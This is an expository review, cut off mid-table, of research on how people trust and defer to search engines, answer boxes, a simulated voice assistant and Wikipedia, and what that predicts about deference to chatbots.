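# What research on trust in search engines and encyclopedias predicts about deference to chatbots

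## What deference to an information source means and how it is measured

Deference to an information source means adopting an answer because the source gave it, without checking it independently. People defer to doctors and railway timetables as well as to websites, often for good reason. Engineers and psychologists were already studying deference by the early 1990s in people who worked with automatic controllers, and other researchers later looked for it in users of search engines and Wikipedia. People now also defer to chatbots, which use large language models to compose answers to questions. The older findings give grounds for predicting how people will treat chatbots, and there are now enough experiments and usage records to test those predictions.

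Suppose someone wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe to take with tablets for high blood pressure. A search engine gives them a ranked list of links with titles and short extracts. They have to choose a page, read it, judge who wrote it, and reconcile it with the next page if the two disagree. Most search engines now also put an AI-generated summary above the list (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026, *The Decision to Verify*), so the line between a search engine and a chatbot has blurred. Wikipedia gives them an article about ibuprofen, with references, that volunteers have written and edited. The article wasn't written to answer their question, so they have to find the relevant passage and work out whether it applies to their own tablets, and they can follow the references for more detail. A chatbot gives them a single answer to the question as they put it, sometimes with links. It selects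 and reconciles the information out of their sight, and they have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Suppose someone believes a chatbot's answer and takes ibuprofen because of it. A researcher could ask how much they trust the chatbot, whether they acted on its answer, or whether they checked another source first. These questions can have quite different answers, even for the same person on the same occasion.

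Trust is a person's stated or felt willingness to depend on a source. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable, and later researchers widely accept this definition. Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine, because real trust presumes good will from the trusted party. Researchers who measure trust use the word in a weaker sense that does not presume good will.

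Reliance means acting on what a source says. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Checking, or verification, means doing something observable to test an answer, such as opening a cited page or consulting a second source. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, someone who feels 90% sure of each answer in a batch is well calibrated if about nine in ten are correct.

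### Why trusting and following come apart

Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable may still follow one's answer about ibuprofen at midnight because the pharmacy is closed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

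People's trust ratings only weakly predict how much they depend on automation. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between the two and found a weighted average of 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. Trust was somewhat better at predicting how often people monitored the automation. People who trusted it more tended to monitor it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that figure rests on three correlations from two small studies. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), adds that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

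People sometimes rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied on AI more than on human experts, even though they trusted the experts more. They rated the experts as more knowledgeable but found AI socially easier to turn to.

Whether trust predicts reliance on AI may depend on the kind of trust being measured. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, a person's general propensity to trust did not predict whether they relied on AI assistance. The researchers expected a closer link with the person's current trust in the particular assistant. They asked users to rate their trust after each decision, then looked at what users did the next time their own first answer differed from the AI's. The expectation is plausible, since a rating given just before a choice should be more closely related to that choice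 than a measure of general disposition.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot and six factual questions. They found that one standard deviation more trust in chatbots was associated with roughly double the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong. But participants filled in the trust scale after the task, so agreeing with the chatbot may have raised their trust ratings, as well as trust making them more likely to agree. People may come to trust what they already depend on, an idea Patton traces to a 1989 paper by Sheridan.

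### When following an answer is reasonable

Anyone who follows a usually reliable source will sometimes accept a wrong answer. The definition above counts each such case as over-reliance, but the person did not necessarily make a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, which can be judged only once the right answer is known. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person follows whichever party is more likely to be right. In the paper's hypothetical example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on one of its rare errors, their reliance is inappropriate by outcome but appropriate by strategy.

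Fok and Weld prefer the second standard, and it does seem better for judging a person's good sense. In practice, though, the person needs some idea of how accurate the source is on this kind of question, and a poor estimate can make a sensible-looking policy perform badly. Experimenters mostly grade by outcome because they can count outcomes. Reasonable people can therefore score high on over-reliance, depending on how good the source was and how much effort checking would have taken.

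### Ways of measuring each outcome

Researchers measure trust by asking participants to rate, often on a seven-point scale, how far they agree with statements about the system. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 different measures of trust in automation. Many are home-made, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of this research, warns that nobody has tested whether such items measure what they should, and that results from different sets of items are hard to compare. Even a better questionnaire would record an attitude rather than behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) concludes that researchers should use questionnaires for trust and measures of behaviour for reliance.

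The usual behavioural method is to show people right and wrong answers and count how often they adopt each. Yazan and colleagues prepared a correct and an incorrect chatbot answer to every question, then showed each participant three correct and three incorrect answers at random. For the same question, some people therefore saw the right answer and others saw the wrong one, which let the researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

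Agreement is an imperfect measure of deference because people can agree with a source without relying on it. Someone who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, will agree with a chatbot that says so. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated their own reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed.

To measure deference, experimenters ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice, then let the person revise their answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, experimenters use "weight of advice", the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves. Someone who guesses 100, reads 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

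Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used some version of this sequence. They object that switching, agreement and final accuracy don't measure whether the person could tell good advice from bad, since copying an accurate machine produces high scores on all three. Two finer measures address this by counting how often people who began wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and how often people who began right kept their own answer when the AI was wrong.

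The sequence suits chatbots badly. The person asking about ibuprofen asked because they had no first answer to revise. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list further problems: a chatbot's answer can be partly right, a user can keep one paragraph and drop another, influence builds up over several turns, and many questions put to chatbots have no agreed correct answer. They suggest comparing what people wrote before and after, and recording whether they click on sources. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports that most measures of over-reliance on language models still assess the outcome rather than how the conversation went.

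The easiest way to measure checking is to ask, and earlier experimenters had participants report after each question whether they had used another source. Yazan and colleagues instead had participants install a browser extension that recorded the address of each page they visited, because the repeated question tires people and some may not want to tell. An average would have hidden that 82 of the 199 participants visited at least one ordinary web page (neither a chatbot nor an AI summary) for each of the six questions, while 63 never visited one.

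The extension recorded which tab was active but not what the person read there, and the number of ordinary pages people opened did not predict whether they answered the question correctly. Participants also knew they were being recorded, and every question page had a "Web Search" button, so they may well have checked more than they would at home.

### Two users and one source

A single acceptance rate can hide the difference between a careless user and a discerning one. For example, two people might each ask 100 questions of a source that answers 80 correctly. Both accept 95% of the right answers, but User A accepts 90% of the wrong ones and User B accepts 40%.

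| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 76 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 18 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 12 |
| All answers accepted | 94 | 84 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 81% | 90% |

A and B show the same under-reliance, each rejecting four correct answers, but A accepts 18 wrong answers and B accepts 8. B is much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. B's acceptance rate is 55 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, while A's is only 5 points higher, so the answers A accepts are about as accurate as the source itself. If both feel 90% sure of what they accepted, B is well calibrated and A is overconfident. The counts do not show how B distinguishes the answers. B might know the subject or look things up, and finding out would require a record of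 B's checking.

User A's 18 is the source's error rate multiplied by A's rate of accepting errors, 0.20 × 0.90. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) does a similar calculation for real models, multiplying how often a model is confidently wrong by how often people rely on confident wording. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models. This calculation assumes that people, like user A, accept confident errors about as readily as confident statements in general.

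The multiplication also means that harm can fall while judgment stays the same. If the source improves from 80 right answers in 100 to 95, A's wrong answers drop from 18 to between 4 and 5. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates two ways people can lose. They can follow advice too often or too rarely overall, or they can fail to tell which advice to follow. In its reanalysis of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the second accounted for most of the loss.

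### What experiments, click logs and surveys can establish

A laboratory experiment can establish a cause. If experimenters randomly assign people to one of two versions of an answer, and one group checks more, the version caused the difference. But the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens outside the laboratory. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI.

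The errors in an experiment can be unusual. Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot wrong half the time. They had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them, so they had to write harder ones. The resulting mistakes may not resemble the ones people usually encounter, and people might behave differently with a source that is wrong less often.

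A click log records what large numbers of people did when they had real questions, but not what they concluded. Someone who reads an AI summary and closes the tab may have believed it, doubted it or known it already. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes a similar limit in stored conversations, which document what users say next but leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A log also cannot establish causes by itself, because people who click on sources probably differ in other ways from people who do not.

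A survey with a well-drawn sample can establish how many people in a country say they trust chatbots or check their answers, but not how many actually do, since "I usually check" may describe a habit, an intention or what the respondent thinks they ought to say. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that none of the earlier work it discusses had directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Testing this would require a trust rating and a record of page visits from the same person, on an ordinary day, for a question they wanted answered.

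## Experiments that altered search results

People mostly click on the first few search results. These are usually also the most relevant, so click counts alone cannot distinguish a preference for good results from position bias, the tendency to look at and choose higher-placed results regardless of their quality. To separate the two, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues rearranged Google's results and tracked students' eyes while they searched (*In Google we trust*, 2007). Each student did ten tasks. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten results in reverse.

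The students strongly favoured the higher links, even when the descriptions under them were less relevant. Those who got a worse ordering looked at the page more carefully but still succeeded less often. Pan and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking over their own reading of the alternatives.

In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018), Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students at a German university, using new tasks about Hamburg and Germany.

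| | Google's order | Top two swapped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent viewing the results page | 16.5 s | 23.4 s | 37.6 s |
| Fixations (pauses of the eye) on the page | 56.9 | 79.6 | 140.4 |
| Results clicked per page | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| First clicks on Google's own top result | about 80% | about 55% | about 50% |

Position still affected where students looked. The top two places drew about as many fixations when they held Google's ninth and tenth results as when they held its first and second. But about half the students who saw the reversed page chose Google's first result from the bottom of the page, and across all three groups a result's relevance predicted clicks much better than its position did.

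The 25 participants were split into three groups, so only eight or nine students saw each ordering, too few to show whether the difference between 2.1 and 1.4 clicks is real. Schultheiß and colleagues point out that most of them studied library and information management and may have taken courses on web searching. Relevance was also measured differently. Pan and colleagues had five outsiders judge it, while the German students rated the results themselves after finishing each task. The students may have rated a link as relevant because they had just found the answer there, which could explain some of the close match between relevance and clicks. In both experiments, position guided attention. The evidence that searchers became more independent of Google in the intervening decade is much weaker, because the country, the tasks and the measure of relevance also changed.

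### Clicking a result and believing it

A click is poor evidence of trust. Someone may click the top link because it is the easiest to try, planning to go back if the page doesn't help. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023), in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, therefore measured clicking and trust separately, in three online experiments with 3,196 people. Participants saw ten results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate ones in random order, and clicked the one they would choose to answer it. They then rated how confident they were that a particular result, or its source, was trustworthy. The page stayed in view with that result highlighted, so they could see where it ranked.

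Each step down the page cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by about 16%. Over nine steps, that leaves the tenth result with about a fifth of the odds of the first. People trusted the results they clicked more than the ones they passed over, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, but neither group's ratings varied with position. Position therefore had a considerable effect on which result people chose, but apparently none on how much they believed a result when asked to consider it.

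Participants in these experiments had to judge results on their merits, which a hurried searcher may never stop to do. They also chose a result without reading the page behind it. Only 2.6% of those who saw a false result clicked on it, but the researchers had picked false results that people in a pilot test readily recognised as false, so the figure is weak evidence about subtler errors. *Misplaced trust?* (Schultheiß and Lewandowski, 2021) cites some contrary evidence from a study of students by Westerwick, in which a high ranking made a page's sponsor seem more credible, and this in turn made the message seem more credible.

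Surveys measure trust in the search engine as a whole. When Schultheiß and Lewandowski surveyed 2,012 German internet users in early 2020, 46% agreed that the information they find through Google is correct and trustworthy, 44% were neutral and 7% disagreed. Only 34% agreed that Google is a fair and unbiased source. In a 2012 American survey that they cite, 73% of respondents trusted most or nearly all of the information they found with search engines. The two surveys can't show whether trust declined, because their countries, questions and answer options differ.

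The German respondents also tried to mark which results on a page were advertisements and which ones website owners could move up the ranking through search engine optimisation. People who trusted Google less did slightly better, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.20. This suggests that people who trust Google more tend to know slightly less about how a results page is produced, but a survey like this cannot establish whether that knowledge lowers trust.

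### Wrong results and wrong answers

Even if rank does not make a page more believable, people can still end up with wrong answers because they read wrong pages. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues gave 60 university students ten questions about medical treatments, such as whether cinnamon helps diabetes. The researchers took the right answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. Students answered two questions without search results. For each of the other eight, they saw ten results, either eight correct and two wrong or the reverse, and could open as many as they liked. For every question, they decided whether the treatment helps, does not help, or has inconclusive evidence.

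Students got 43% of the answers right without any results, 65% with mostly correct results and 23% with mostly wrong ones. Guessing at random among the three options would have scored 33%. Harmful decisions, meaning answers that were the opposite of the truth, made up 20% of answers without results and between 35% and 41% with mostly wrong results. Students did worse with mostly wrong results than with none, even though every page had a correct result in the top three. On the cinnamon question, half the students answered correctly without results, but none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results did.

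The position of the first correct result made less difference. When most results were correct, accuracy was 70% if the first correct result ranked first and 59% if it ranked third. When most results were wrong, accuracy was 23% in both cases. The overall effect of rank was not statistically significant, although 60 people may be too few to detect a modest effect.

These students opened about 3.5 results per question, and those who opened more made fewer harmful decisions. But most of the results available to them were wrong, and the experiment did not let them search again. By the strategy-based standard that Fok and Weld prefer, agreeing with eight pages out of ten is not obviously foolish, at least for someone who assumes the pages are independent of each other. Students who said they knew a treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, but they did no better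 than students who were shown no results.

How often real searchers face such pages depends on the question. Pogacar and colleagues modelled the eight-to-two split on an audit by White and Hassan, who found that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for medical treatments said the treatment helped. Such results favour the wrong answer only when the treatment doesn't work, so pages full of wrong answers are a realistic worry for ineffective treatments but less so for effective ones.

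In earlier experiments, White and Horvitz had asked people for their beliefs before they searched, and found those beliefs hard to shift. Pogacar and colleagues deliberately left that question out, because a participant who has stated a belief must admit a mistake to change it. The usual measures of deference also require a first answer, and giving one may make people more stubborn than they would be in ordinary use.

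Abualsaud and Smucker, in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* (2019), reanalyzed the click data from this experiment and found that the last page people opened predicted their answer better than the first. Among students with mostly wrong results, 41% answered correctly if their last click was on a correct page and 18% if it was on a wrong one. The gap for the first click was smaller, 29% against 21%. Perhaps people remember the most recent page best. It is just as plausible that they stop searching when they reach a page that agrees with what they already think, in which case the last click reflects their belief rather than causing it. Abualsaud and Smucker acknowledge they cannot rule this out, because nobody recorded what the students believed beforehand.

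### Searching to check a news story

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching online to check false news stories made people more likely to believe them. Media literacy guides often recommend such searches when people are unsure about a story. Participants read popular news articles, in most of the studies within two or three days of publication, and judged whether they were true. The researchers encouraged or required some participants to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often people rated a story as true.

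| Study | Comparison | False stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As study 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As study 2, stories about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Searchers with non-searchers, Google searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

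As the right-hand column shows, in the two studies that compared separate groups, searching raised belief in true stories slightly more than in false ones. Searchers became more believing in general and only slightly better, if at all, at telling them apart. In the before-and-after studies, belief rose more for the false stories. In study 2, nearly 18% of people who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to true after searching, while only about 6% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. The before-and-after studies had no group that judged a story twice without searching, so part of the change may come from being asked again, though it is hard to see why that alone would raise belief more for false stories.

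Study 5 gives the best clue to who is affected. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. When people searched about a false story, 38% of them got at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true stories. The rise in false belief was concentrated among people whose results included at least 10% of links to unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites believed the false stories no more than those who had not searched. This comparison was not randomised, since people's own queries helped determine what they saw, and Aslett and colleagues do not call it causal.

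The wording of the query seems to matter. About 9% of queries consisted of the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, against 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because such queries tend to find the article itself, but it remained large (57% against 18%) after the researchers removed the original article from the count. One false story claimed that Covid lockdowns would lead to an "engineered famine". Among queries containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did. Reputable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so people who searched for it mostly found the outlets that had used it. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search with the headline or address. Political agreement with the story may also have raised exposure to unreliable sites, but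 the evidence was weaker.

Checking can also reduce belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and rated their content as less credible after searching the internet, with the average falling from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers already doubted the videos before they searched, while Aslett and colleagues' participants were often undecided or wrong, which may explain part of the difference in results. Checking helps only if the second source is better than the first, or at least does not repeat its mistake.

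### Opinions, order and exposure

Many people search on questions that have no agreed answer, such as whom to vote for. Epstein and Robertson reported in 2015 that biased rankings could change undecided voters' preferences, and called this the search engine manipulation effect. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from the same group, describes the 2015 work as five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, in which biased results shifted the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

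Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on topics outside elections: artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. They included only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. Participants read short summaries of both sides, chose a side, and then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that listed the same 30 real web pages for everyone. One group saw the pages sorted from one extreme to the other, a second group saw them sorted in the opposite direction, and a control group saw pages from the two sides alternate.

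In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups initially chose the side that their search results would favour, and 155 chose it after searching. Epstein and Li report this as a 25.0% increase, compared with 30.9% and 17.8% for the other two topics. When asked whether anything had bothered them, 38% of the people in the two biased groups mentioned the slant.

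Epstein and Li write that others have replicated the effect many times, fully or in part. But they cite 15 works for this, and elsewhere they list eight of those as their own group's experiments. Repeating a study with the same mock search engine and the same kind of online volunteers can show that the result wasn't due to chance, but it also repeats any flaw in the method.

The order of search results might affect attitudes because people give extra weight to whatever ranks highest, or because they adopt the majority view among the pages they read. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) call the second explanation an exposure effect in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*. Draws and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two by giving people lists that were balanced overall but ordered with different degrees of bias. They found that attitudes changed no more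 under one ordering than another, and their exploratory analysis pointed to exposure instead.

This need not contradict Epstein's results. When his group ran a similar experiment with election candidates, people opened about four of the 30 results on average. In a list sorted from one extreme to the other, the first four all take the same side, so order may work by affecting what people read. In a short, balanced list, someone who reads a few descriptions sees both sides whatever the order. Pogacar and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Changing the mix of pages changed accuracy by 42 points, while moving the first correct page from third place to first changed it by at most 11. The explanation also applies to sources that supply only one answer, since a person who reads nothing else sees no other view.

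### Snippets, answer boxes and a simulated voice assistant

A featured snippet, or answer box, is a single answer that a search engine extracts and shows above its ranked results, where AI summaries now often appear. Snippets resemble a chatbot's reply more closely than a list of links does, because the search engine has already picked the answer.

Bink and colleagues recruited 182 people with mild or neutral views on school uniforms, intellectual property rights, or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw a results page with a snippet arguing for or against, above ordinary results that alternated between the two sides. People who saw a favourable snippet moved an average of 0.55 points in favour on a seven-point scale, and those who saw an opposing one moved 0.28 points against. Only 18% clicked on anything, so any change in most people's views came from the short extracts on the results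 page. Half of all clicks went to the page the snippet came from.

Some participants adopted the snippet's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic or functional. Of 99 people who had not already used the snippet's kind of argument, 32% used it after searching. They compare this with the one in seven they would expect by chance. That baseline seems too simple, because it assumes that every kind of argument is equally likely to occur to people on every topic. Judging by their written comments, many participants had thought about the question, and one rejected a snippet because its source did not look reputable. Among people whose mild view conflicted with the snippet, 14% shifted toward its position.

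The experiment had no group without a snippet, and the snippet was always also the top result, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the box rather than from being first. Bink and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment on health questions which suggests that the box itself has some effect. People judged information in a snippet to be more credible than information in other results, whether or not it was accurate, and wrong snippets could leave people with false beliefs that contradicted their earlier views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found no such boost from rank alone, so presenting one result as the answer may persuade people more than merely listing it first.

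Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, ran three experiments with American voters and Australian candidates, whom the voters barely knew. In the first, an answer box with the same bias as the search results added little to the results' effect on votes, but people who saw the box clicked on 21% fewer results. In the second, the ranked results were neutral and only the box was biased, with blunt statements such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". The number of people choosing the candidate favoured in the box rose by 38.6%.

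Participants' ratings of the candidates on overall impression, trust and likeability did not shift significantly towards the favoured one. Epstein and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the box contained almost no information about either politician. The change in votes therefore looks more like deference than persuasion, because people seem to have followed the recommendation without forming a better opinion of the candidate.

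The third experiment used a simulated voice assistant modelled on Amazon's Alexa. The 1,138 participants chose from a list of ten questions and heard answers that favoured one candidate. In a typical answer, some participants heard that one man wanted a stronger relationship with the United States and that his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Others heard the same answer with the names swapped, so only the names could explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. The number choosing the favoured candidate rose by 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. In the control groups, where answers alternated between the candidates, votes changed by 7% or less.

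After a single answer, which listeners had nothing to compare with, only about 5% mentioned bias, compared with 41% after six answers that all leaned the same way. Noticing the bias did not reliably keep people from being swayed. With four answers, those who noticed it shifted far less than those who did not (21.7% against 75.0%), but with six answers the two groups shifted by almost the same amount.

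These participants had little choice but to rely on the assistant. All they knew about each candidate came from a biography of about 120 words, they could not look anything up, and nothing depended on their vote. It is reasonable in that position to lean towards the candidate who sounds better. The experiment measures how far an answer moves people who have almost no other information, which is the case for some of the questions people ask chatbots, but by no means all.

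### What the "up to" figures can support

Summaries of this work often quote its largest numbers, such as up to 80% of undecided voters or more than 65% from a voice assistant. These are relative increases in the number of people choosing the favoured side, not shares of people who changed their minds. Epstein and colleagues give an example in which 100 undecided voters would normally split evenly, and a 39% increase moves about 19.5 of them. The table converts four results on the same basis. The first uses actual counts, and the others assume an even split at the start.

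| Experiment | Published increase | Favoured side before | Favoured side after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased results on artificial intelligence | 25.0% | 50 in 100 | 63 in 100 |
| Answer box above neutral results | 38.6% | 50 in 100 | 69 in 100 |
| One spoken answer | 43.8% | 50 in 100 | 72 in 100 |
| Six spoken answers | 65.8% | 50 in 100 | 83 in 100 |

These are still large effects for a few minutes' exposure. The 80% figure, however, comes from particular demographic groups within the 2015 experiments. Anyone who divides a sample into enough small groups will find one with a large shift, partly by chance. In an extreme case from the voice assistant experiment, a subgroup of eight people showed an increase of 300%, which Epstein and colleagues mark as questionable.

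Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased answer boxes could shift more than 2.9 million votes in an American national election. They start with 150 million voters, suppose that 10% are undecided, take half of those, and multiply by 0.39. The estimate assumes that all of these voters rely on answer boxes and that all the answers favour the same candidate. It also assumes that people's first reactions to an unknown foreign politician predict how they vote at home after months of news and advertising. Epstein and colleagues argue that the true figure could be higher, since real voters would see the same bias repeatedly. That is possible, but none of these experiments followed anyone beyond a single session.

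The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Bink's group in Germany and Pogacar's in Canada used different materials, topics and measures, and people in their experiments also moved towards whatever the results favoured. A single slanted answer can probably change which side someone picks when they have no settled view and no other source at hand. The "up to" figures from one group's mock search engine and mock assistant cannot establish how many people such an answer would move on a subject they know or care about, or for how long.

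## How readers judge and check Wikipedia

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and other readers see the change at once. The site keeps a public record of every edit, so readers can find out who changed what and when. Wikipedia's rules also require that readers be able to check that information comes from a reliable source. Editors therefore add numbered footnotes that lead to a list of references at the bottom of the page. About 80% of those references link to the source (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*).

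A Wikipedia article gives one account, whereas a page of ten search results can show readers sources that disagree. Wikipedia's editors argue on a separate discussion page that most readers have no reason to open. In *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008) repeat Denning and colleagues' list of six risks of using Wikipedia. Coverage is uneven, and readers may not know whether the content is accurate, what the editors' motives are, how much the editors know, how often the text changes, or whether the cited sources are independent. Kittur and colleagues attribute all of these except uneven coverage to information readers can't see, rather than to the text itself. The edit history and references could supply some of this information, but only to readers who look at them.

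### How accurate Wikipedia is

Whether it is sensible to rely on Wikipedia without checking depends on how often it is wrong. The best-known test is a news investigation by the journal Nature, which Jim Giles reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005). The journal sent experts 50 pairs of entries on the same science topics, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, an average of about four and three per entry. They found four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, in each encyclopedia.

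Some articles were much worse than average. A historian who had written a book on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on him and 8 in Britannica's. Several reviewers also complained that the Wikipedia article they read was confusing and badly organised.

Encyclopædia Britannica attacked Nature's comparison and its conclusions in *Fatally Flawed* (2006), complaining in part that the journal had not verified its reviewers' findings. According to Newswatch's *Britannica bites back in Wikipedia row* (2006), a reviewer had marked Britannica wrong for dating a book by the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar to 1942 instead of 1943, and Britannica cited the Library of Congress in its defence. Its editor in chief said that dozens of the supposed inaccuracies were not inaccuracies. Nature (2006) rejected the accusations and maintained that the comparison was fair.

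Careless reviewing would have distorted the error totals more than the comparison between the encyclopedias, because reviewers didn't know which one they were reading and should have been about equally careless with both. Even if the totals are right, four errors per article is not an error rate for individual facts. If a typical article made 100 statements that someone might look up and four were false, 96% would be correct, but the journal did not count correct statements, and its totals included omissions.

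Later evidence is patchier. *Trust in Online Information* (Lucassen, 2013) cites 2010 work by Rajagopalan and colleagues as showing that Wikipedia's quality is high compared with professionally maintained databases. Chesney found in 2006 that experts rated articles in their own field as more credible than non-experts did, which suggests that the articles were not full of mistakes, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level (Lucassen and Schraagen, 2010, *Trust in Wikipedia*). Someone who looks up a routine scientific fact and doesn't check it is therefore probably behaving reasonably by Fok and Weld's strategy-based standard. There is less reason to be confident about other subjects, or about an article where a vandal has changed a single date or number, which is much harder to spot than a page replaced with nonsense.

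### What readers look at

Lucassen and Schraagen asked 12 university students to each judge the trustworthiness of ten Wikipedia articles while thinking aloud. Half the articles were on subjects the student knew something about. The researchers removed warning boxes and quality badges, and the students could not visit other pages.

Of the 1,147 comments about trustworthiness, 26% concerned the text, 26% the references and 13% the pictures. Students mentioned the number of references more often than their quality. They almost never commented on whether the text was correct unless they knew the subject. On unfamiliar subjects, they talked more about whether an article was clear, complete or long enough. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave an average rating of 1.76 to articles that Wikipedia's volunteer assessors had graded highly and 0.52 to the rest.

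These students had been told to judge trustworthiness, and Lucassen and Schraagen suspect that people hardly do so in ordinary use. Attention to references may also be a habit of university students. When Lucassen repeated the exercise with different age groups, references accounted for about 30% of comments from undergraduates and postgraduates, but secondary-school pupils did not consider them at all. The pupils tried to judge whether the facts were right even when the subject was unfamiliar, and several said they couldn't tell. They trusted the good and poor articles equally, which is not clearly a mistake, because the poor articles were real ones that Lucassen expected to be mostly accurate, only shorter and less well referenced.

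Lucassen and Schraagen explain such differences with the 3S-model, named after semantic, surface and source features. Semantic features include whether the statements are accurate, complete and neutral, and only someone who knows the subject can judge them well. Surface features include length, pictures and the presence of references. Readers can judge by these without knowing the subject, but they need some idea of how the features relate to quality. Readers can also ignore the article's features and rely on their past experience with the source, Wikipedia. People combine these approaches, and each new judgement adds to their experience of the source.

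The model predicts that a well-educated reader with no knowledge of a subject will miss factual errors in an article that looks respectable.

### Planted errors and unrelated references

To test this, Lucassen and Schraagen put false statements into three Dutch Wikipedia articles about car engines. One altered passage claimed that V-shaped engines take up more space than other designs, although manufacturers use them because they take up less. Two garage owners who saw the true and false statements side by side identified 92% of them correctly. The researchers then recruited 657 people from online forums, showed each one article, and then asked whether they trusted the information in it. They counted 317 people as experts because they worked in the car industry or had cars as a hobby.

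| Version of the article | Experts who trusted it | Novices who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.2% | 69.8% |
| Errors in 25% of the concepts | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Errors in 50% of the concepts | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| Errors in 50% of the concepts and in the definition | 64.6% | 72.7% |

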